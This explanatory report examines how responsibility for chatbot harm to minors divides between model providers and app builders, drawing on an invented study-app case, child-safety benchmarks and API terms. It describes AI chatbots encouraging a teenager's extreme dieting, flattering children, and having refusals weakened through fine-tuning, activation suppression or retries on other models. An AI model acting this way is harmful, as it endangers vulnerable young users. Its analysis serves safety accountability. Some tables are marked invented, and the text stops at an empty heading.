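# Dividing responsibility between foundation model providers and app builders for harm to minors

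## How a chatbot app is built on another company's model

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Nearly every current chatbot runs on a foundation model, a general AI model that a company has trained on broad data and that many different products can use. Training such a model costs far more than building an app, so many apps depend on two companies. The model provider trains the model and supplies it to others. The app builder uses it to make a product for the public. The product is called a wrapper app if its answers come mainly from the other company's model, with the builder's own instructions and screens around it.

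When such an app gives harmful advice to a minor (a person under 18), it is often unclear which company is responsible. No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a call for legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Instead, there is a mixture of private contracts, app-store rules, state statutes, older consumer and privacy law, and lawsuits. Much of this depends on what each company knew and what it could have changed, which in turn depends on how the app works.

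Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot. Among those aged 13 to 15, 71% had. Of the children who used AI of any kind, 57% had asked it about their health or body and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Children named ChatGPT and Google's tools, by a wide margin, as the AI they use most, so much of this use happens in apps whose maker also trained the model. But 38% had used AI learning tools, and a child using one of those can't easily tell whose model produces the answers. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported from a separate survey that 36% of nine-year-olds have used one.

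### The running example (invented)

The following case is invented and describes no real company or child.

A small company sells a study app through an app store. The app offers homework help and, in a separate tab, a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The company rents the chatbot's model from a model provider and gives it standing instructions to be supportive and never lecture. A 15-year-old asks the companion about extreme dieting for several weeks, gets encouraging answers, and ends up in hospital.

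The app never requested the app store's age signal, a message giving the user's age band. The model provider's computers processed the text of the conversations, but the provider received nothing that indicated the user's age.

### One message, from the phone to the model and back

Suppose the teenager types a question about skipping dinner. Before sending it, the app adds the system prompt, which contains the builder's standing instructions and is normally never seen by users, and as much of the chat history as the builder chooses to include. The app sends all of this to the provider's computers through an API, the paid connection between an app and a hosted model. There the model processes it as one long text and produces a reply, which is sent back to the phone.

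The conversation history matters because the model retains nothing from one message to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for renting the company's Claude models, describes the connection as stateless by default, meaning the app sends the full conversation again with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also calls each request "independent and stateless", though it offers to store conversations on its own servers so the builder doesn't have to resend them. Either way, OpenAI charges for the earlier messages again each time the model processes them, which gives builders a financial reason to shorten the history. If the study app sends only the last few exchanges, the model receives a mild question about dinner without the preceding weeks of conversation.

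Anthropic also lets builders write the chatbot's side of the earlier conversation themselves. This has legitimate uses, such as showing the model the style of answer they want, but it means that the history in a request doesn't prove what the model said before. On newer Claude models, builders can also insert an instruction partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the system prompt. A builder who anticipated talk of extreme dieting could program the app to detect it and instruct the model to drop its cheerful manner and urge the user to see a doctor.

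Both the provider and the builder can add safeguards. The provider trains the model to refuse some requests and may also run classifiers, which are separate programs that score text for forbidden content. The builder can screen the user's question before sending it to the model, and the answer before showing it to the user. OpenAI offers builders ready-made teen-safety policies for use with a downloadable filter model. It calls these policies a starting point and says developers are "best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products. A model provider has an obvious interest in taking that view, but the builder does know more about who the product is for.

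The app also determines what a child sees after the model refuses a request. When Claude declines, Anthropic's API marks the response as a refusal and names the category of policy that triggered it. The app's code can then show a helpline number or a bland apology. It can also retry the request on another model, and Anthropic's documentation links to instructions for doing so.

### What each party sees and can change

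Besides the two companies, an app store and a parent stand between the teenager and the model. Sometimes there is also a cloud reseller, a computing company that supplies another firm's model through its own service. The table shows their positions in the study-app case, with a reseller added for comparison.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of each request and answer; no age | The model's behaviour for all customers, its own filters, the builder's access |
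| Cloud reseller, if there is one | The text that passes through its service | Its own filters and the builder's access to the service |
| App builder | The conversations, the account, and the age signal if it asks | The system prompt, the history it sends, its filters, the choice of model, age checks, the companion tab itself |
| App store | The age band and the download; no conversations | The app's listing and age rating |
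| Parent | The app on the phone, and the conversations only if the teenager shows them | Permission to use the app or the phone |

The table doesn't show how long the provider can look back at conversations. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary for safety. If harm develops over several weeks and is discovered only after a hospital stay, the earliest conversations may no longer be in the provider's logs when someone asks for them. The app builder may still have its own copy.

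Some customers get OpenAI's approval to keep their content out of these logs, an arrangement called zero data retention. They then take on responsibility for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the safety systems that originally came with this arrangement judged each interaction separately, while some serious risks appear only across many. The company was thinking mainly of people who probe its safeguards or disguise threats as research. A slow slide into extreme dieting could be missed in the same way, since few of the questions would look alarming alone. A request normally includes the chat history, which partly offsets the problem because even a check on a single request can cover whatever history the builder sends. OpenAI has since introduced automated monitoring that looks for patterns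 across related interactions without letting its staff read them.

The larger gap concerns users' ages. OpenAI says on the site of ConnectSafely, an online-safety organisation, that its own app, ChatGPT, uses an age-prediction system to identify users who may be under 18 and apply protections automatically. A company that rents a model has to find out its users' ages for itself. To help the provider tell users apart, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises builders to attach a safety identifier to their requests, a scrambled code that stands for one user without giving a name. With such a code, the provider could have noticed that a single person kept returning to the subject of food, but it still would not have known that the person was 15.

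A builder may also get access to a model through a reseller. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to Claude through a service called Bedrock, and its *Anthropic Claude Messages API* shows the builder sending its system prompt to Bedrock. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes how Microsoft's own systems and staff analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and signs of misuse. The company that monitors for abuse may therefore have neither trained the model nor built the app.

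Complaints do not reliably close these gaps. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (Center for American Progress, 2024) looked at My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat that ran on OpenAI's technology. From inside the app, users could report a bad answer only to Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require Snapchat to pass the report on. A builder that has broken the provider's rules has no reason to report itself. Many problems also never lead to a complaint. Of the young chatbot users in the Common Sense Media survey, 17% had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. Parents often do not know to ask. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 64% of teenagers say they use chatbots, but only about half of parents say their teenager does.

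### Own model, rented model, open-weight model

How far control divides depends on how the builder gets its model, and there are three common arrangements.

One company may make both the model and the app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It trains the model, writes the system prompt, runs the filters, keeps the logs and decides how thoroughly to check users' ages. People can still dispute whether it took enough care, and the app store may share some responsibility, but the company cannot blame another company for the model's training or the app's instructions.

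The study app's builder rents a hosted model. The provider keeps the model on computers it controls, so it can update the model, monitor its use and cut off a customer. The builder controls nearly everything around the model. Sometimes the builder also controls part of the model's behaviour, because some providers offer fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model responds. The Center for American Progress pointed out that the provider may have no relationship with the people who use such an app.

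The builder can instead run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. The model's maker then never receives the conversations, so it cannot log or filter them, and it cannot cut the builder off by closing its account. The builder can also fine-tune the model as it likes, including to weaken the refusals the maker trained into it. If the study app had worked this way, the model's maker would probably have learned of the 15-year-old from a news report or a lawsuit.

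Responsibility is hardest to place when the model comes from elsewhere, because no single company has both all the facts and all the means of preventing harm. With the rented model, the provider had the text, the store had the age, and the builder had the text and could have asked for the age. Only the builder was able to put the two together, which looks like a strong case against it. The builder replies that it is a small company, that it cannot retrain the model, and that it could reasonably expect a general model from a large provider to recognise dangerous dieting without special instructions. The provider answers that it supplied a general tool and that somebody else told the tool to be supportive and never lecture, and these statements can all be true at once.

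When a model's weights are open, the app builder has nearly complete control over it, and the maker's position is easier to defend. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, notes that many AI harms are outside a model developer's sole control. If hundreds of applications use one open-source model, it says, it may be unfair to blame the model's creators when a particular application fails. But the guide also says that a weakness in a foundation model can pass into every application that uses it. If the maker fixes that weakness, the fix could protect teenagers in hundreds of apps, though with an open-weight model it helps only in apps whose builders install the new version.

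One way to divide responsibility is to assign it to the least-cost avoider, a term from the economics of law for the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this principle to companies that control an application's design and the setting in which people use the model. They argue that these companies should answer for design flaws and foreseeable failures, while users should answer for sophisticated misuse that a company could not reasonably anticipate. It is highly foreseeable that a teenager will ask a companion chatbot about food and weight, so on this reasoning the study app's builder should be the first to answer for the harm.

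The principle still leaves the provider with some responsibility, because which party can act most cheaply depends on the safeguard. Requesting an age signal costs the builder little, and the provider could not have done it at all. But teaching a model to recognise an eating disorder as it develops over a long conversation takes data, expertise and testing that a small app company is unlikely to have. A large provider can do that work once and spread the cost over all its customers.

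## Tracing a harmful answer to the model or the app

To decide who should have prevented a harm, investigators must first work out which safeguard failed, and they can rarely tell from the harmful answer alone. Suppose the study app's companion told the 15-year-old that skipping dinner takes willpower. The same answer could appear because the provider trained the model poorly or because the builder's instruction never to lecture overrode good training.

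### Who controls each safeguard

The table assumes that the builder rents its model. Teen settings are ready-made rules that a provider offers for users under 18.

| Safeguard | Who can add it | Who can weaken it | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Provider; builder, through fine-tuning | Provider, with a new version; builder, through fine-tuning or a persona; user, by pressing | Enough text to reveal the danger |
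| Provider's classifiers | Provider or reseller | Provider; builder, by sending little history | Requests and answers, ideally tied to one user |
| Teen settings for the model | Provider | Builder, by leaving them off | That the user is a minor |
| System prompt and persona | Builder | Builder; user, over a long conversation | The app's purpose and audience |
| Memory and chat history | Builder | Builder, by cutting it; user, by deleting it | Earlier conversations |
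| Builder's filters | Builder | Builder | The question, the draft answer and preferably the age |
| Age check | Builder, with help from the app store | Builder, by not asking; teenager, with a false birth date | Birth date, age signal or patterns of use |
| Session limits | Builder | Builder; teenager, by starting a new chat | Total time across all chats |
| Crisis referral | Both companies | Builder, with instructions to stay cheerful; provider, through poor training | Signs of crisis, the user's country and, for alerts, a parent's contact details |

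A model trained to refuse harmful requests can respond only to what the text reveals. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) tested models in 1,200 conversations with simulated children and argues that safety training implicitly assumes a typical adult user. An answer about fasting that suits a healthy adult may be dangerous for a 15-year-old who is already losing weight.

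Responsibility for crisis referral is hard to assign because a model can suggest a helpline in its answer and an app can display one in a fixed panel. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a test of finished apps by a child-safety benchmarking project, found that Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line that has been out of service since 2023. A model can pick up an outdated number from old training text, but an app builder can prevent the error by putting a checked number in the app's code. Meta makes both the model and the app, so it could have prevented the error in either one.

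### What tests with simulated children show

Most tests of this kind use an AI model to play the child. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest one here, separates the effects of the model and the app fairly well, because it ran the same scenarios with no system prompt and with a protective one. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about suicide, eating disorders, medication, attachment to the chatbot and similar matters. The researchers expanded these into 983 variants and ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots through APIs. The protective prompt, used in half the conversations, stated that the user was aged 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage help from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence.

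The failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. The scoring method raised both figures, because it counted a chatbot as failing a safety criterion for a whole scenario if it failed that criterion in any variant. Still, every chatbot improved with the prompt, which any builder could write in an afternoon.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time without a prompt, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% of the time even with the prompt. Providers are responsible for how their models behave, but app builders choose which model to use.

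The prompt cut failures over emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but it hardly changed some others. Chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without it, and the rate at which they failed to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. A builder that followed the advice to tell the model about its young users would still have had these problems. A better prompt might have reduced them, but Mock and colleagues tested only one. They based it on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18 because many companies keep their real prompts secret.

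Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reported that models failed nearly half of the scenarios in the KORA benchmark. Telling them the child's age raised scores by 26 points on average, but by only 14 points for psychological and emotional safety. Herlin concluded that models can already behave differently with children but don't do so by default. The provider can therefore argue that the builder could have told the model the child's age, and the builder can argue that the provider chose the default.

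*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. Rewording a question so that it clearly came from a child raised the average score by 0.89 points. Stating the child's age in the system prompt raised it by 1.67 points over the original wording. So a model can partly infer from the wording that the user is a child, but stating the age works better, and the app builder is the one who can do that.

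The effect of a particular sentence in a system prompt is hard to predict, so an app builder can't assume that a well-meant instruction will work as intended. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) put 299 unsafe questions to six models that are now old. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of them when its system prompt described it as a teaching assistant for children, and 97.0% when the prompt said it was helping 12-year-olds with maths and should not answer anything irrelevant. Refusals fell in all six models when a further sentence asked for answers that were safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old. That may not mean the answers became more dangerous, since the test counted a careful, age-appropriate answer as a failure to refuse.

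These experiments mostly add protective instructions, whereas the study app's builder told its companion to be supportive and never lecture. The closest evidence on personas is KORA's test of 11 apps, in which 47% of 1,144 conversations were graded as failing. Apps built for school did better than companions and general assistants, and the best predictor of safety was whether an app avoided flattering the child. One app told a lonely 10-year-old, "I'd choose you every day." The comparison is loose because the apps differed in much more than their personas.

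#### Fine-tuning

Further training can make a model safer or less safe. Khoo and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.3 and a version of it trained further to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model. With the strictest prompt, the original refused 92.6% of the unsafe questions and the retrained version refused 22.4%. As far as the test shows, nobody intended to make the retrained version unsafe for children.

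Arif and colleagues needed an open-weight model to play a child asking awkward questions, but it sometimes refused. They suppressed the part of its internal activity associated with refusal, and then found no refusals in a check of 500 messages. They also trained a small Llama model on 22,097 examples of good answers to children. Three annotators compared its answers with those of a larger model on 90 questions, and each preferred the small model's answers in at least 53 cases. A builder that fine-tunes a model therefore can't treat the original maker's safety record, good or bad, as its own. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) studies how to trace a model's behaviour to the stage of training that shaped it.

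#### Long conversations

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of mental-health support found that chatbots often answered a single clear question well but became much less safe in longer exchanges. Mock and colleagues measured one reason, which is that users push back when the chatbot sets a limit. They copied a conversation at that point, then had the simulated teenager accept the limit in one copy and push back in another. Without the protective prompt, pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.8 percentage points on mental-health diagnosis and 11.9 on substance misuse.

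The prompt helped unevenly here too. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures involving emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and by only 1.6 with it. Yet Arif and colleagues found that stating a child's age improved answers without significantly slowing their decline over five turns. That decline came mostly from stock refusals and lost warmth, and less from harmful content. Neither study tested anything nearly as long as several weeks of conversation about food, and the conversations in SAFE-Teen ended after 20 exchanges at most.

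### When one company controls both layers

ChatGPT is a useful comparison because OpenAI makes both the model and the app. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens that August. It adds prompts, classifiers and interface features to the existing product when an account appears to belong to a 13- to 17-year-old. The institute had already tested ChatGPT that summer, so it repeated its prompts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000.

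The model mostly refused to give harmful information. ChatGPT generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused to tell a simulated 13-year-old with an eating disorder the minimum number of calories to eat. It was weaker at offering help. Psychiatrists had chosen 201 prompts in advance as serious enough to need a crisis resource. The share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, and the share that offered any professional resource fell from 77% to 74%. The share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT fell below the institute's 95% minimum for detecting clear crises in suicide and self-harm, in disordered eating, and in psychosis and mania.

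Parental alerts did worse. Testers created more than a dozen teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. One persona was a 17-year-old with a history of residential treatment who wanted support for cutting calories and mentioned fainting. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and the institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI called the findings inaccurate because most of the testing might have ended before parental controls were fully active. This is a serious objection to the alert test, but it doesn't explain the missing referrals in ChatGPT's answers. Common Sense Media takes funding from OpenAI, so it had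 no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

The age test best shows whether a failure lies in the model or the app. Testers registered accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, writing as young teenagers would. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the age correctly, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. The app failed to act on an age stated in the conversation, even though one company runs both the app and the model. In the study app, the same information would have had to pass between a store, a builder and a provider.

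Even this before-and-after design can't fully separate the model from the app. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, which could account for some of the differences. This matters little for assigning responsibility for ChatGPT, since OpenAI controls both the model and the app. But when an app builder rents its model from another company, which of them has to pay for a harm could depend on whether the model or the app caused it.

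### Replaying the conversation

A more direct method is to rerun the conversation, changing one layer at a time. Builders already have a rough version of this method. Herlin's *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer* describes testing a model with no system prompt, then with a prompt giving the child's age range, and then testing the builder's own app. One builder, Pebble, changed model providers partly because of the results. KORA uses typical conversations, though, and an investigation would need to rerun the conversation that produced the harmful answer.

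For the study app, investigators would first write down what counts as a harmful answer, such as one that praises or encourages extreme dieting. They would then send the teenager's last message before such an answer to the bare model, with no system prompt. Next they would add the builder's system prompt, then the chat history exactly as the app sent it, and then the app's filters. Finally, they would swap in another provider's model and keep the rest of the setup the same.

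Each version has to run many times because a model picks its words partly at random. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* gives this as the reason for repeating prompts. Suppose the bare model gives harmful answers 9% of the time. Ten replays would then have a 39% chance of producing no harmful answer, which would make the provider look blameless.

**All the results below are invented.** Each version ran 200 times.

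| What the model received | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Last question only | 2 (1%) |
| Last question and the builder's system prompt | 10 (5%) |
| Chat history, no system prompt | 18 (9%) |
| Chat history and the builder's system prompt | 124 (62%) |
| The same, with the app's filters on | 118 (59%) |
| The same, with filters, the user's age and teen-safety instructions | 48 (24%) |
| Chat history and the builder's system prompt, on another provider's model | 20 (10%) |
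| Chat history, no system prompt, on another provider's model | 6 (3%) |

With 200 runs, the 62% figure could be off by about seven points either way, so the filters' apparent effect may be due to chance. That would make sense if the builder had designed them to catch swearing and sexual content. The system prompt's effect is far too large to be due to chance.

The provider would point out that removing the builder's prompt cuts the rate of harmful answers from 62% to 9%, a reduction of about 85%. The builder would reply that changing the model cuts the rate from 62% to 10%, a reduction of about 84%. The two reductions add up to well over 100% because most of the harmful answers required both the builder's instruction and a model that would follow it.

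One way to calculate a single split is to start from the safest combination, at 3%, and introduce the two causes one after the other. If the builder's prompt comes first, it adds 7 points and the model then adds 52. If the model comes first, it adds 6 points and the prompt then adds 53. Averaging the two orders gives the builder 30 points and the provider 29. These averages don't measure carelessness, and courts have their own tests of causation. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a fuller calculation, in which each party's share depends on its degree of fault as well as on how far its design choices caused a foreseeable harm.

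The result also depends heavily on the model used for comparison. In SAFE-Teen, failure rates without a protective prompt ranged from 14.0% to 62.4% across models, so nearly any provider would look negligent compared with the best model and careful compared with the worst. A fair comparison would use models of similar price and date that the builder could have rented. Investigators could also ask the same questions in the app's homework tab, which presumably uses the same model. Safe answers there would suggest that the companion's instructions caused the harmful answer.

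The chat history contains weeks of encouraging answers that the model wrote under the builder's system prompt, so the 9% rate for history without the prompt still partly reflects the prompt. Investigators could start again from the first message with a simulated teenager, as Mock and colleagues did. But the simulated conversation would soon diverge from the real one, and the provider and builder could each object to the direction it took.

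The parties may also disagree about how to grade the answers. In SAFE-Teen, the AI judge matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of items, but most of those items concerned only whether a safety criterion applied. When the judge rated actual responses, agreement was more modest, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, based on 58 cases. An investigation into one child's injury would need human experts to grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

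Even a low rate of harmful answers can expose a teenager who asks many questions. If the bare model gave harmful answers to 9% of such questions, a teenager who asked 30 of them would have about a 94% chance of receiving at least one, assuming each answer was independent. The model was already dangerous without the builder's prompt, but the prompt turned occasional bad answers into steady encouragement, which is probably worse for someone developing an eating disorder.

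Finally, a replay can identify a safeguard that would have helped without showing that anyone was responsible for providing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses the same problem in software, argues that a checking component is at fault for missing an error only if it was responsible for that check, not merely because it could have caught the error. On this view, the provider's classifiers are at fault for missing the dieting only if the provider had undertaken to look for it. The principle is sensible, but it rewards companies that promise little, so it works only if a contract or a law has assigned the important checks to someone.

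### The records a replay needs

An investigator can follow this procedure only with a fairly complete record of what the app sent, what it received, and how both companies had configured their systems at the time.

| Record | Who usually holds it | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and randomness settings | Builder and provider | The builder logs only a general model name |
| System prompt and filter settings on each date | Builder | The builder overwrites the old text |
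| Full requests, including the history sent | Builder; provider for a limited time | Either company deletes its logs |
| Original answers, refusals and retries on other models | Builder; provider in part | The app saves only the final text |
| The model's written reasoning, if any | Provider; sometimes the builder | The provider returns a summary or nothing |
| Age signal and stated birth date | App store and builder | The builder never asks for them |
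| What appeared on the screen | Builder and the teenager's phone | The user deletes the chat |

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can be especially useful because it may show whether the model overlooked a danger or noticed it and carried on. Mock and colleagues examined this text for nine chatbots. When the reasoning identified a risk but did not plan every step the situation called for, 58% of the answers failed. When it planned all of them, 14% failed. If the study app's logs contained a line recognising a possible eating disorder, followed by a reminder not to lecture, they would show that both the model's training and the builder's instruction affected the answer. Such text is not a complete account of how a model reached its answer, and five other chatbots in the study returned only summaries of their reasoning.

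A harmful answer becomes harder to trace over time because the provider may delete its logs within weeks. Even if the logs still exist, finding one teenager's requests among millions may depend on a safety identifier that the builder never attached.

The app builder may hold the only full copy of the evidence, though it is also one of the companies under suspicion. It may have deleted the chats for good privacy reasons. Its copy may also differ from what the model wrote, since builders can edit the conversation history. Screenshots from the teenager's phone could help check the visible conversation, but they wouldn't show the system prompt.

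A provider can also retire a hosted model, after which outsiders can no longer run it. A replay on a newer version could make the original look much better or much worse than it was. In Herlin's test of 32 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, but the later GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. With an open-weight model, a builder that saves the model file can run the same model years later.

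Even when every record survives, the randomness in a model's outputs still makes a harmful answer hard to trace. Investigators can set the randomness to zero, which makes the answers much more repeatable, but they would then be testing a different configuration from the one the teenager used. With the original settings, they can say that harmful answers were common with the builder's prompt and rare without it, but they can't establish what the model would have written on one particular evening if the prompt had been different.

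## What usage policies and API terms require of app builders

A builder's duty to provide a particular safeguard often first appears in the contract it accepts to use a provider's model. The API terms cover payment, suspension and losses. They also bind the builder to the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model.

Companies revise these documents often. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, and ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of online terms, dates Anthropic's current policy to November 12, 2026. The API terms are older. ConductAtlas dates OpenAI's current agreement with business customers to January 1, 2026, and Anthropic's to June 17, 2025. The OpenAI clauses discussed below come from the agreement's May 2025 text. Most of them reappear in the April 2026 version for US government customers.

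### Whether a builder may serve minors

Providers disagree on whether minors should use apps built on their models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March 23, forbid builders to use the API in any app that is aimed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them. The ban plainly covers homework apps, and the likely-use condition would extend it to many apps that never mention children. Google applies this ban to builders even though its own tools are among those that American children use most.

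OpenAI allows apps for minors, but its agreement requires builders to get consent from a parent or guardian before letting a minor use the service. The agreement doesn't set a minimum age or specify how builders should obtain consent, so a ticked box might be enough. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, also barred builders from sending OpenAI personal information about children under 13. The May 2025 agreement dropped that restriction but kept the consent requirement.

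Anthropic also allows apps that serve minors, and asks more of their builders. Its *Usage Policy* requires any product that lets minors interact directly with its models to follow additional guidelines. According to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, these cover age verification, content filtering, monitoring and reporting, and legal compliance and disclosure. Anthropic describes them as a range of possible measures, so builders have considerable freedom to choose which to adopt. Other companies may therefore offer Claude to minors, even though Anthropic limits its own consumer apps to adults.

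Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so its rules come as a licence with the download. The Llama 4 licence, from April 2025, has no special conditions for apps that minors use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | Meta (Llama 4 licence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps for minors | Allowed with a parent's consent | Allowed with added safeguards | Banned if under-18s are likely users | No specific rule |
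| Telling users that they are talking to AI | No general duty, but no deceit or impersonation | Required in each session or on the screen | No deceptive claims that a human wrote the answers | No claims that a human wrote the answers |
| Monitoring | Automated and manual | Automated detection and monitoring | Automated flags and staff review | None |
| Penalties | Suspension or termination | Warning, slower service, suspension or termination | Loss of access | Loss of the licence |
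| Cap on the provider's liability to the builder | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' fees | In Google's general API terms | No amount, but no liability for indirect losses |
| Claims the builder must cover | Those related to its app, its content or a breach | Those related to inputs or to prohibited use | In Google's general API terms | Those arising from its use of the model |

### What the rules forbid

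OpenAI now bans using its services to promote unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors or to shame them for their bodies or appearance. It also bans promoting disordered eating to anyone. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the changes about children and teenagers as clarifications.

Anthropic's ban on promoting eating disorders applies at every age. It also covers content that presents weight or shape as a measure of a person's worth or discipline. Telling a 15-year-old that skipping dinner takes willpower comes close to that. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that facilitates self-harm, and Google would have to decide whether extreme dieting counts.

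The study app's companion almost certainly produced content that all three companies try to prevent, but it's less clear who broke the rule. The builder asked for a supportive chatbot and never asked for diet tips. The teenager typed questions, and the provider's model wrote the encouraging answers.

The contracts place most of the responsibility on the builder. OpenAI makes a builder responsible for all activity under its account, including what the app's users do. It also transfers ownership of the model's answers to the builder and makes the builder "solely responsible" for deciding whether they suit its purpose. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise leave it to the customer to judge whether answers are appropriate before sharing them. A small company running a live chatbot can only do this through automatic screening, because its staff cannot read every reply before users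 see it.

Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review medical advice about an individual, including any assessment of a mental health condition, before that individual receives it. General education about nutrition is exempt. The rule fits a companion chatbot badly. The builder can comply only by keeping the chatbot away from individual medical advice, but a safe companion has to notice when a teenager's questions suggest an eating disorder, and Anthropic lists interpreting someone's symptoms for triage among the uses that need human review. The sensible reading is probably that the chatbot may urge the teenager to see a doctor but may not offer a diagnosis.

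### How a provider enforces its rules

Enforcement starts at sign-up, where providers check little about the app itself. OpenAI used to review apps before launch. According to the changelog in its usage policies, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and about two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their apps. It said it would use automated and manual monitoring instead. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give other companies direct access to its models, but not for ordinary apps that use a model to power their features.

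Anthropic can ask a customer to verify its identity and explain how it uses Claude, and the customer must cooperate with reasonable requests. Anthropic could ask the study app's builder how it checks ages, but Anthropic would first need some reason to single out that builder.

Once an app is running, the provider's classifiers scan requests and answers. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a system that keeps prompts and answers for 55 days and lets authorised employees examine what its filters flag. That is nearly twice OpenAI's usual 30 days, so it would cover more of a user's conversations if they turned to extreme dieting over several weeks. However, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* exempts customers with a separate form of contract, called a Master Agreement, from this logging by default, and other customers can apply for an exception.

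Outside complaints can reveal what the classifiers missed, but a parent often won't know whom to tell. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI but doesn't require them to name Claude. OpenAI's agreement makes the provider even harder to identify, since it forbids either company to make public statements about their relationship without written permission. Those clauses have ordinary commercial purposes, such as preventing a customer from implying an endorsement, but they also mean that the mother of the 15-year-old may find only the study app's own support address.

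A provider that finds a breach can usually take several steps before cutting off the customer. Google Cloud may ask the customer for clarification, and may suspend the customer if the behaviour continues or the abuse is severe. Anthropic may send a warning or slow the app's access. OpenAI allows appeals and promises reasonable efforts to notify a customer before suspension, but it may act without notice when necessary. If an app's companion chatbot breaks the rules, suspension can also remove the app's homework help.

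#### What the provider can detect without an age

Some rules are much easier to enforce than others, because a provider sees the conversation but very little of the app around it.

| Rule | What would prove a breach | What the provider normally has |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement of eating disorders at any age | The conversation | The text, if the builder sends enough history |
| No promotion of unhealthy dieting to minors | The conversation and the user's age | The text but no age |
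| Consent from a parent | The builder's sign-up records | Nothing |
| Age checks and other added safeguards | The app's design and settings | Nothing unless it asks |
| No apps that minors are likely to use | The app's marketing and audience | The system prompt, which may describe the app's purpose |
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | The app's screens | Nothing, unless the notice is part of a reply |

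A rule that applies to users of every age is therefore the most useful one for a provider to enforce. Anthropic could act on the companion's answers about dieting without knowing that the user was 15. A rule written only for minors may be stricter, but a provider that never receives the user's age can't apply it reliably.

The provider could try to guess users' ages from the text, since teenagers mention homework, teachers and parents. OpenAI already predicts ages in ChatGPT, but a provider that sees only API traffic has less information about each user. When most users are adults, even a fairly accurate method will mistake many of them for minors.

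Suppose minors hold 50,000 of every million conversations about dieting and adults hold the other 950,000. A classifier that recognises 80% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors would flag 40,000 conversations with minors and 47,500 with adults. These figures are invented, but they show why the right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A provider could reasonably use such a guess to make the model more careful about calorie limits, but suspending an app on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

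A provider can tell more easily whether an app serves minors than whether a particular user is a minor. A system prompt that describes a study helper, followed by thousands of questions about algebra homework, strongly suggests that minors use the app. The provider already processes this text, so it could ask the builder about the app's audience without identifying any child. This seems the most practical way to enforce rules on minors. A builder could evade the question by writing a vague system prompt or lying, though a lie would leave a record.

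### The FoloToy case

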